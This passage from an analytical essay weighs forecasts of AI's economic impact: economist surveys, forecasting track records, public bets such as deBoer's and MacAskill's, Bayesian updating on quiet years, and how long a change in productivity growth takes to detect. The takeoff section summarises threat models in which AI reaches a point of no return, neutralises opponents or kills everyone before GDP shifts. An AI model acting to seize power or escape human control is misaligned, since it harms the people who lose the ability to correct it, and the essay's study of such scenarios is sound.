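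The survey could also have missed a smaller chance of explosive growth. Respondents also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, and the economists' median 90th percentile for growth was 4.0 percent overall and 5.5 percent in the rapid scenario for 2025–29. An economist who saw a 5 percent chance of explosive growth could have given the same three numbers as one who thought it impossible. To combine the forecasts, the researchers fitted a bell curve to each person's three numbers, which assigns almost no probability to extreme growth unless the 90th percentile is already high. They also capped growth at 10 percent, although some experts had forecast much more.

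In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected AI to advance rapidly but economic measures to stay fairly flat. Cunningham points out that disagreement between forecasters or uncertainty about the speed of AI progress could produce this pattern. For example, if everyone expects a sudden jump but each person picks a different year, the median forecast may barely change in any given year.

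Forecasts conditional on the rapid scenario will also be hard to score, because nobody can check them if AI in 2030 looks like the moderate scenario instead. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

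Two economists may forecast different growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues tried to find out which matters more. They measured the total variance of the economists' forecasts, a standard measure of spread, and split it into four parts (in percent of the total):

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2025–29 | GDP growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2050 |
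|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7 | 75.3 | 56.7 |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1 | 19.4 | 39.7 |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Most of the spread comes from the uncertainty that individual economists report in their own forecasts. About 98 percent of the disagreement between economists on growth is about what AI would do to the economy, and 2 percent is about how fast AI will improve.

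The economists' other answers help explain this. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. But they expect rapid progress to raise growth in 2025–29 by only about one percentage point, so raising the probability from 6.7 to 20 percent adds 0.13 points to expected growth. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario vary far more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

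Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, used published forecasts and came to the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he says forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress, and much less about how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace people.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different forecasters. Cunningham compared forecasts such as Acemoglu's, which assumes AI roughly like that of 2023, with models such as Epoch AI's, in which full automation arrives by 2034. Forecasts based on such different technology would differ even if the forecasters agreed on all the economics. The economists in the survey were all asked about the same three scenarios, and few expected growth close to Epoch's, even in the rapid one.

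The method also makes disagreement about AI look smaller than it is. For this calculation the researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios, but economists differed widely over those two, with the middle half giving the slow scenario from 17 to 60 percent. That difference alone could shift expected growth by about a quarter of a percentage point, but the researchers' method counts it as disagreement about the economy. The scenarios also stop at 2030. Two economists might both expect moderate progress until then, but one might expect full automation by 2040 and the other might expect AI to stall. Their forecasts for 2050 would differ because of AI, but this would also be counted as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues warn that people may have imagined different systems when they read the same description. They think the effect was small, because respondents' written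 comments mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, with faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

Even so, faster AI progress alone might do little to change economists' growth forecasts. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

### Forecasts of AI progress

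Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress in AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they expect something within six months, readers should expect it in six to 18 months.

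| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
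| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4 percent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most people's. Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July.

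Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7 percent. The median forecasts were 60 percent on a test of simple computer use and 62 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and the results were 72.6 and 82 percent. The FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was higher than Todd's for a year later, so some people did expect the progress. But all three forecasts were too low. Forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks in an earlier Metaculus tournament with prize money, according to Open Philanthropy.

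People have also been overconfident in their forecasts. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90 percent confident would contain the answer. One question was what share of human competitors the best AI would beat in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so scattered that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini found that respondents were overconfident on every question, whether or not they expected AGI soon.

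*AI 2027* has been one of the more accurate forecasts. Todd, linking to an assessment by the scenario's authors, estimates that events are moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace it described. At that rate, a development forecast for 30 months after publication would take 33 to 43 months. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But events have so far tested only the early part of the scenario, before AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Critics object much more to the later part.

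### Forecasts of the economy

Forecasters who were right about AI progress may still be wrong about its economic effects. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that those who said AI would improve very quickly have been right, but that this makes the absence of disruptive change more puzzling for those who said it would transform the world.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment over the past 18 months. This is little evidence of skill, because a forecast of no dramatic change would have been correct in most 18-month periods since the Second World War. It also doesn't show whether the same people will foresee a dramatic change.

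The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose ideas influenced several founders of AI companies, has a longer forecasting record. In January 2001 he wrote that accelerating technology would let the US economy grow safely by more than 3.5 percent a year, and that recessions would probably be shallow and short. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, compares these forecasts with later data. Between 2002 and 2024, annual growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, early in the housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. The recession that began at the end of 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s.

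Kurzweil replied in a 2024 book that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services. He may be partly right, but then GDP could also miss much of the value of future AI, and he could no longer cite faster GDP growth as a likely result of AI. His forecast came long before today's AI, and 3.5 percent is far from explosive growth. Still, he expected exponential progress in computing to speed up the economy, which did not happen over two decades of such progress.

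The deadlines for more recent forecasts of fast growth have not yet passed. FAI quotes Elon Musk as expecting double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years. He made the forecast no later than January 2026, so the deadline for double-digit growth is July 2027 at the latest. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon guessed that growth would exceed 5 percent in 2027. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly growth since late 2020 and found that 5 percent in a quarter would be within the normal range, but 10 percent would be far outside it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in May 2025 that AI could push the US unemployment rate to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. The rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026 and had not started to rise.

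### Public bets

Some people have put money on these questions, which forces them to say exactly what would count as a transformation. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer proposed a bet to Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to *AI 2027*. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer complains that people keep asking him to take predictions seriously when they can't show him the effects now. According to a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, he based the bet on economic statistics because they are more or less objective, whereas people can keep redefining a term like AGI.

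DeBoer would win only if all 17 of his conditions held on 14 February 2029. They appear in full in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*:

| Measure (United States) | Condition |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | At most 18 percent |
| Labour force participation, ages 25–54 | At least 68 percent |
| Jobs in each occupational category used by BLS | No category down by 50 percent or more |
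| Real GDP, compared with February 2026 | Between 30 percent lower and 35 percent higher |
| Nonfarm labour productivity | Growth of at most 8 percent in any year and 20 percent over three years |
| S&P 500 share index, compared with February 2026 | Between 60 percent lower and 225 percent higher |
| Consumer price inflation, three-year average | Between −2 and 18 percent a year |
| Median profit margin of Fortune 500 companies | Between 2 and 35 percent |
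| Five largest companies' share of the S&P 500's value | At most 65 percent |
| Jobs in professional and business services | Down by at most 35 percent |
| Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers combined | Down by at most 45 percent |
| Median real wage in computer and mathematical jobs | Down by at most 60 percent |
| Extra earnings of graduates over people with only high school | At least 30 percent |
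| Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1 | Below 0.60 |
| Income share of the top 1 percent | Below 35 percent |
| Wealth share of the top 0.1 percent | Below 30 percent |
| Median household income relative to the mean | Down by at most 40 percent |

Alexander balked at the offer, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026).

Most of the limits are very wide. GDP could grow by 10 percent a year for three years without exceeding its limit. The productivity limit is tighter, but output per hour could still rise by 6 percent a year, about three times the recent rate, and count as normal. The deadline is a bigger problem. In a joint essay with Kapoor and Narayanan, the *AI 2027* team also said that early 2029 would probably look much like late 2025, so DeBoer could win on every condition without proving the team wrong.

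He could also lose without any transformation. BLS uses both broad occupational categories and very narrow ones, and the bet's terms don't specify which count. If the narrow ones do, he would lose if one small occupation lost half its jobs. zeshen, a user of the forum LessWrong, agreed with deBoer on every condition except this one. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave deBoer a 60 percent chance of meeting all 17 conditions. In a second Manifold market, *Will the US economy still be normal*, they gave the condition on occupations alone a 71 percent chance. His chance of meeting all the conditions can't exceed his chance of meeting that one, so much of the doubt about his bet could come from this one badly worded clause.

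In a simpler bet, described in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, Grilo (2025) staked $2,000 against Manheim's $1,000 that the US unemployment rate in 2027 would be below 8 percent. At those odds, Grilo gains on average only if the chance of unemployment staying below 8 percent is more than two-thirds. Unemployment would have to double from its present level for him to lose. A severe recession could cause that without AI, as in 2009, so a win for Manheim would not show that AI had replaced workers.

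The largest of these bets, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) with terms dated August 2026, tests explosive growth more directly. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen $25,000 each, on very fast growth by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 against it. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15 percent above its highest level in all quarters at least a year earlier. For example, if the highest figure up to the spring of 2031 were $75,000, GDP per person would have to reach $86,250 by the spring of 2032. Because growth is measured from the peak, a rebound from a deep recession would not count by itself. The population count includes only humans, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. The stakes rise with inflation, and the bet ends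 as soon as official data show a qualifying quarter.

MacAskill's side risks $1 to win $4, so it breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. If both sides are betting to make money, MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen should think the chance is higher than that, and Moll and Ho should think it is lower. MacAskill's side may need to be even more confident, because $4 would be worth less to them if everyone had become much richer.

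The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed put far less probability on growth this fast. They gave the scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance, and their median 90th percentile for average growth in 2045–49 under that scenario was 7 percent. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 1.4 percent that AI progresses rapidly by 2030 and growth averages above 7 percent in 2045–49. A single year of 15 percent growth is more likely than a five-year average that high, but this can't account for much of the difference between 1.4 and 20 percent.

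## How much should ordinary data change a forecast?

MacAskill's bet on explosive growth runs until the end of 2033. Most of the statistics that arrive before then may well be ordinary, and both sides will have to decide how much to make of them. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows how:

odds after an observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of a view are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. Someone who gives a view 30 percent and its rival 70 percent puts the view's odds at 30/70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the view is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

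Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster thought the rapid-transformation view and the gradual-change view equally likely. On the gradual-change view, ordinary US growth through 2026 was almost certain, say 99 percent. On the rapid-transformation view it was nearly as certain, say 96 percent, because few people who hold that view expected growth to leave its historical range so soon. The likelihood ratio is 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97, so ordinary growth lowers the probability of a rapid transformation from 50 percent to 49. For a version of the view that made double-digit growth by 2026 90 percent likely, the ratio is about 0.1 and the probability falls from 50 percent to 9, while a version that made such growth certain is refuted.

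The 96 percent is an illustration, but it fits the joint essay by Kapoor and colleagues, in which both camps expected an ordinary early 2029. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely", because they thought strong AGI in 2027 was plausible, though faster than they expected. So we should learn more from the next two years than from the last two. If the team gave an ordinary early 2029 a 60 percent chance and their opponents gave it 98 percent, a reader who started with even odds between the two views would give the team's view 38 percent after an uneventful 2027 and 2028.

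### Counting quiet years

Most people who expect a transformation spread their expectations over many years, so each ordinary year eliminates part of the forecast. Take a forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance that growth will leave its historical range within ten years, with 3 percent on each year, and a 70 percent chance that it won't. After three ordinary years, the 9 percent on those years is gone. The remaining possibilities add up to 91 percent, and 21 of those 91 points are on a break in growth:

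0.21 / 0.91 = 23 percent

The odds form gives the same answer. If a break was coming within the ten years, there was a 70 percent chance that the first three years would be quiet. The odds therefore fall from 0.43 to 0.43 × 0.7, or 0.30, which is a probability of 23 percent.

After six ordinary years, the forecaster's probability that growth will take off before the ten years are up should fall to 0.12/0.82, or 15 percent. The probability that it will take off in the next year should rise slightly, from 3 percent at the start to 3.3 percent after three years (0.03/0.91) and 3.7 percent after six (0.03/0.82).

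A forecaster who expects the change sooner has more to lose. Suppose the 30 percent consists of 6 percent on each of the first four years and 1 percent on each of the other six:

| Ordinary years so far | Even forecast: break by year ten | Even forecast: break next year | Early forecast: break by year ten | Early forecast: break next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.0% | 30% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 23% | 3.3% | 15% | 7.3% |
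| 6 | 15% | 3.7% | 5% | 1.4% |
| 9 | 4% | 4.1% | 1% | 1.4% |

Three ordinary years lower the early forecast as much as six lower the even one. A late forecast, with 1 percent on each of the first six years and 6 percent on each of the last four, falls only from 30 percent to 26 percent after six ordinary years.

All these figures are based on the assumption that a break would show up in the statistics in the year it happened. Noise and revisions can delay that, so a quiet year should change a forecast slightly less than the figures imply.

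### Moving the date

Forecasters who expected an early change and did not get it often move the date. They may have good reasons, but they need new evidence to restore the original probability. After three ordinary years, the early forecast is down to 15 percent. Suppose the forecaster now announces a fresh 30 percent for the next ten years, again with 6 percent on each of the first four. That raises the odds from 0.17 to 0.43, which requires new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.5. (The new period also ends three years later than the old one. If the old forecast had 1 percent on each of those extra years, a ratio of 1.9 would be enough.) A large advance in AI might supply such evidence, but the absence of the change by the earlier date can't. Someone who restarts the forecast three times without new evidence has inflated the odds by a factor of between 7 and 16.

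A forecaster can keep pushing back the date of a break in growth without cheating or contradicting themselves. If they think a break has a 10 percent chance of happening in any given year, their median date will stay about six and a half years away until one happens. Other people should still lose confidence in the forecast after ten ordinary years in a row. The forecaster would have given such a run a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, while someone who expected no break would have given it nearly 100 percent. Someone who started with even odds between the two views should now give the forecaster's view a 26 percent chance of being right.

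The same arithmetic applies to the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose median dates for strong AGI moved back by two to four years between April and November 2025. The passage of time explains hardly any of this shift. Someone whose median is 2028 or later presumably gave strong AGI very little chance of arriving in the summer of 2025, so its failure to arrive then should move the median by weeks at most. GDP also had almost nothing to do with the shift, so judging whether the forecasters moved their dates honestly requires examining the other reasons they gave.

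### Would growth speed up first?

Ordinary growth counts more heavily against a transformation in, say, 2031 if growth would pick up well beforehand. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted that it would. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and to double over some eight-year period before it doubles in two. People who write about AI risk call this a "slow takeoff", although doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year and doubling in eight takes 9 percent. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, so if he is right, several years of much faster growth must still come before output doubles in a single year.

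Even so, the warning might be short. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is the sum of what people and AI produce. If AI's output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI's output goes from equal to people's output to three times as much. The table shows how much AI would add to growth in the years before that, ignoring any growth in people's output. It also shows a faster case, in which AI's output grows tenfold each year.

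| Years before output doubles in a year | Added growth if AI output triples yearly | Added growth if AI output grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8% | almost 0 |
| 4 | 2.4% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 7.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 11% |

Tripling is the borderline case for Christiano's prediction. Output falls just short of doubling in the preceding four years, and a little growth in what people produce is enough to make up the difference. In the tenfold case, output rises by only about an eighth in those four years, so the prediction fails.

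If AI added less than one percentage point to world growth in 2026, and that contribution tripled every year, the earliest year in which the world economy could double would be 2031. With tenfold growth in the contribution each year, it would be 2029. Ordinary data can therefore rule out an explosion in the next year or two, but not one in the early 2030s. These dates would change if bottlenecks kept AI from being a perfect replacement for people.

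Kokotajlo (2020), who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI could bring a point of no return before economic growth changes at all. After that point, people would have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but the two may require different abilities and follow them after different delays, so Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect them together. He thinks the point of no return will probably come first, though he calls his arguments inconclusive and allows that it could come years after growth speeds up.

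One of his reasons is cost, since new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI must be cheaper than workers in many jobs to raise growth across the economy, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could already be the real power behind a political faction. Conquest can also be faster than product development. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, while companies need years to design new products, test them and build factories. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI to themselves and never let it reach the market.

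His historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans, and it was fairly clear that Europe would dominate the rest of the world. Yet world output was apparently still on its old trend, and its growth did not pick up much until about 1850.

Christiano was not persuaded. He told Kokotajlo that companies will develop AI products much faster than past products, so they could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. He also disputed the precedent, an objection that Kokotajlo takes seriously. Population data, a rough guide to output before industrialisation, give the objection some support. Britain's population grew by about 0.1 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, but by about 0.4 percent between 1500 and 1700. Growth in one of the leading colonial powers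 had therefore changed well before 1700, which someone looking only at world totals could easily have missed. This gives AI forecasters a reason to watch growth in the leading countries and industries as well as in the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, goes further than Kokotajlo. In a debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he said he expected world GDP to stay on trend until AI abruptly killed everyone. He gave two main reasons. First, he argued that regulation keeps new technology out of the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the time after that goes to bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. Second, he argued that a small improvement can make a huge difference when it crosses a threshold. For example, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was not accurate enough to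 replace other methods, but its successor was. Similarly, chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

Christiano answered the point about chimpanzees in his original essay. He argues that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being useful, but developers will try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should grow more steadily. The argument from regulation is stronger for some industries than for others. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* gives housing and medicine as examples, but few rules stop a company from using AI to write software. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which passed $100 billion a year in July 2026, suggests that AI well short of Yudkowsky's threshold can earn a great deal. But that revenue is only about a thousandth of world output, so it does little to show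 that such AI could double the economy in four years.

A surge in growth would not prove that there was still time to act. Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to change the economy quickly. World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, as Christiano predicted, but only after the point of no return has passed.

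A forecaster who finds both sides plausible can average the probabilities they imply. Suppose the question is whether output will double within a year in 2031. In the tripling case, AI would already add 7 percentage points to growth in 2028, so the chance of ordinary growth that year would be perhaps 5 percent. If Yudkowsky is right, it would be about 95 percent. A forecaster who gives the two accounts equal weight would put the chance at 50 percent, and an ordinary 2028 would then halve the odds of a doubling in 2031. Someone who fully accepts Yudkowsky's account would learn almost nothing from an ordinary 2028.

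Many arguments about ordinary data assume Christiano's answer without defending it. Kokotajlo reports hearing that anyone who gives transformative AI a 50 percent chance by 2032 must also give a chance close to 50 percent to world growth of 8 percent a year by 2025. World growth in 2025 was far below 8 percent, so anyone who accepted this argument should now think transformative AI by 2032 very unlikely. But a forecaster who gave such an early surge only a 10 percent chance, even if transformative AI was coming by 2032, should have moved only from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

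### Could any data count against the view?

If growth stays on trend until the world ends, nobody can use GDP to test Yudkowsky's forecast until it is too late, and critics can fairly complain about that. But for the same reason, he can't cite GDP as support, and neither can his opponents when growth is ordinary.

Bayes' rule also sets a general limit on how far anyone can protect a forecast from evidence. In the even ten-year forecast, there is a 9 percent chance of a break within three years, which would raise the forecaster's probability to 100 percent. There is a 91 percent chance of three ordinary years, which would lower it to 23.1 percent. The average is

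0.09 × 100 + 0.91 × 23.1 = 30 percent

which is where the forecaster started. This is true of every consistent forecast: the possible later probabilities, each weighted by its chance, average out to the present one. So if someone would treat fast growth in 2027 as support for their view, they must treat ordinary growth in 2027 as evidence against it. The evidence against may be very weak, because most of the probability was on ordinary growth to begin with. But anyone who says that ordinary growth would mean nothing at all must also think that fast growth in 2027 is impossible, or that it would mean nothing either.

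A harder problem arises when people who hold a view haven't made a prediction and their critics supply one. Suppose that people who expect a sudden jump thought AI's annual revenue just before the jump could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Revenue has now passed four of the six without a jump, which had a one-in-three chance on their view. If Christiano's view made revenue of this size almost certain, the odds should have moved by a factor of three in his favour. But someone who expects a jump might reply that they always thought $100 billion was easy to reach, and that only revenue in the trillions would have surprised them. Their likelihood ratio would then be close to 1. This reply isn't very convincing, but it can't be refuted, because nobody can establish afterwards what they would have predicted.

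Most versions of the rapid-transformation view are easier to test than Yudkowsky's. Christiano's, for example, specifies an order of events. A forecast that GDP can't test may still be proved wrong in other ways, such as if AI stops improving. The objection is strongest against people who switch between versions, citing GDP when it rises and calling it irrelevant when it doesn't.

### The long record of steady growth

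A sceptic might object that 30 percent is far too high a starting probability for a break, given 150 years of steady US growth. If we knew nothing else, we could use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not happened yet. After *n* years without a break, it gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next year. With *n* at 150, the chance is 0.66 percent for the next year and about 6 percent for the next ten years.

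The low base rate is a sensible starting point. To get from 6 percent to 30, a forecaster needs evidence about AI with a likelihood ratio of about 6.5. A single observation is unlikely to be that strong, but everything people have learned about AI since 2020 could be. Forecasters should therefore say what their evidence is and how strong they think it is, but the base rate should not decide the forecast by itself.

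Recent ordinary growth also adds little to the sceptic's case. Three more years of ordinary growth lower the probability given by Laplace's rule from 0.66 percent to 0.65 percent. A sceptic who cites the long record and then treats the 2026 figures as a second, equally strong argument is counting nearly the same evidence twice.

Ordinary growth would be much stronger evidence against a rapid transformation if AI could already do most tasks and firms were free to use it. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80 percent chance that such AI would push growth out of its historical range within five years, and another puts the chance at 5 percent. Both expect ordinary growth before that AI exists, so seeing it then wouldn't favor either view. But if the two views started out equally likely, five years of ordinary growth after the AI arrived would lower the first view's probability from 50 to 17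 percent. Ordinary growth can therefore count more against a rapid transformation as AI improves, even though better AI also makes an early transformation more likely.

History also gives a base rate for growth that jumps without first rising gradually. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for precedents using Christiano's definition. One period it points to is 10,000 BC to 4,000 BC, but estimates of world output for that period are little more than guesses. The industrial revolution took generations to raise world growth. This record favours Christiano over Yudkowsky, but weakly, because people drove all the earlier accelerations, and people could not copy themselves or work at the speed of a computer.

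### Rules for updating

People remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were, so the most useful habit is to write down, before a result is known, how likely each view makes it. Christiano and Yudkowsky did this for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gives AI less than an 8 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gives it more than 16 percent, so a gold medal was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast. Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to 40 percent, which again corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.

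In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the Olympiad's president confirmed that this was a gold-medal score, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Yudkowsky had made a better forecast of this than Christiano, who could not plausibly say that he had expected it all along. But a likelihood ratio of 2 moves even odds only to 67 percent, and a result in mathematics is little evidence about whether growth will rise before AI becomes dangerous.

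In a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader was about 80 percent confident that language models would not push annual GDP growth above 20 percent within ten years, and about as confident that risks from AI persuasion would materialise in that time. Separating the two forecasts is wise, since ordinary growth would be evidence about the first but not the second. The growth forecast is also easy to check. The persuasion forecast is too easy to fulfil, because it counts as correct if the subject merely becomes a mainstream topic of discussion.

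Forecasters should count quiet years from the date of their original forecast, not from its latest revision. Someone who in 2020 gave a 30 percent chance of a break by 2030, spread evenly over the decade, has now seen six ordinary years and should be at about 15 percent unless other evidence has raised the figure. Likewise, sceptics who predicted in 2020 that AI would stay too weak to do skilled work should count its progress since then against their forecast.

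Finally, a forecaster should not count one trend twice. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* makes this point about the gold medal. Two months before the Olympiad, Google had announced that its system could solve a medium-hard problem from the US competition, so only people who had missed the earlier results should have changed their minds much in July.

Forecasters can also count the same economic evidence twice. GDP and gross domestic income measure the same total, so similar growth in both is close to a single observation. Twelve quiet quarters are the same evidence as three quiet years, reported more often. In the forecast that spreads its probability evenly over ten years, three quiet years multiply the odds by 0.7 and leave a probability of 23 percent. A forecaster who applied the 0.7 once for the annual figures and again for the quarterly ones would wrongly lower the probability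 to 17 percent.

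## How long would a change in growth take to show?

Years of ordinary growth are evidence against a break in growth only if a break would show up in the statistics soon after it happened. A large break would show up quickly, but a small one could stay hidden for decades, because productivity growth varies so much from year to year that a slightly higher average looks like chance.

### The size of the change

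Between 1988 and 2019, output per hour in US private nonfarm businesses grew by an average of 2.0 percent a year. Annual growth ranged from −0.2 percent in 2011 to 4.4 percent in 2009, according to BLS data in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series on FRED, the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year lies from the average, was 1.3 percentage points, the same as in FRED's *Private Business Sector* series, which includes farms.

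Suppose growth rises by δ percentage points and stays higher. A forecaster averages growth over the next *n* years and announces a rise if chance alone would produce such a high average at most 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5 percent test. Good and bad years partly cancel out in an average, so its standard deviation is only 1.3/√*n*. To have an 80 percent chance of catching a real rise, the forecaster needs

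n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 1.3/δ)² = 10.4/δ²

years of data. The 1.645 keeps false alarms to 5 percent and the 0.842 gives the 80 percent chance of success. Both numbers come from the bell curve. A one-point rise takes about ten years to detect, and halving the rise makes the wait four times as long. The table applies the formula to several forecasts, treating each as an immediate and permanent rise in US productivity growth from 2 percent.

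| Forecast | Extra growth (points a year) | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | about 2,100 |
| OECD | 0.5 | 42 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 1 | 10 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 5 |
| Korinek and Suh | 5.6 | 1 |
| Epoch AI | 27 | 1 |

A rise of more than 3.2 points would probably pass the test in one year. A rise of ten points is almost eight standard deviations, so the first year of data would leave no real doubt.

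By the same test, the recent pickup in US productivity growth, from 1.5 percent a year to 2.2 percent since the end of 2019, could be due to chance. Even if the old trend was exactly 1.5 percent, chance would produce a gap that large over nearly seven years about 8 percent of the time.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula optimistically assumes that the forecaster knows the old average exactly. If they have to estimate it from the 32 years up to 2019, they need 15 or 16 years to detect a one-point rise. They could never reliably detect a half-point rise, because their estimate of the old average would be too uncertain.

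The size of the noise is also debatable. Including 2020 to 2024 raises the standard deviation to 1.45 points, and a one-point rise in growth would then take 13 years to show. But part of the variation before 2020 comes from a real change in trend, the faster growth between 1997 and 2004. If the standard deviation is measured separately within the periods before, during and after that boom, it is 1.1 points, and the rise would take seven years to show.

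The formula also treats each year as an independent draw from a bell curve, but recessions produce extreme years more often than a bell curve would. For a single year, the test signals a rise if productivity grows by more than 4.1 percent. Productivity growth passed that threshold in 1992, 2002, 2009 and 2020, always during or soon after a recession, when firms tend to cut hours faster than output. None of those years began a lasting acceleration. Checking GDP as well would have shown that 2009 and 2020 were false alarms, because output fell in both years.

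Finally, the forecaster has to know which year to start counting from. Testing each new year separately gives a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm in ten years, even if the trend never changes.

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update the odds of a change each year, without waiting for a statistical test to detect one. A year of growth one point above the old average is 1.34 times as likely if the trend has risen by a point as if it hasn't risen. One such year changes the odds only slightly, but ten in a row multiply them by 19. For a half-point rise in the trend, a year of growth half a point above the old average multiplies the odds by only 1.08.

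### When growth climbs gradually

Explosive growth would probably build in steps rather than jump straight from 2 percent to 30. If AI's output tripled every year and US productivity followed, the year in which AI added 2.4 percentage points to growth would have a 58 percent chance of passing the test. The next year AI would add 7.1 points, and the change would be unmistakable. It would show in the statistics about three years before output doubled within a year. If AI's output grew tenfold each year, the only unmistakable sign would come in the last year before the doubling.

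GDP and productivity data can therefore quickly test a forecast that growth will rise by several percentage points by a stated date, and can show within about a year that explosive growth has started. They are much less useful for testing forecasts of gradual change. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030. Even if AI added a full half point from the start, four years of data would have only a 19 percent chance of revealing it.

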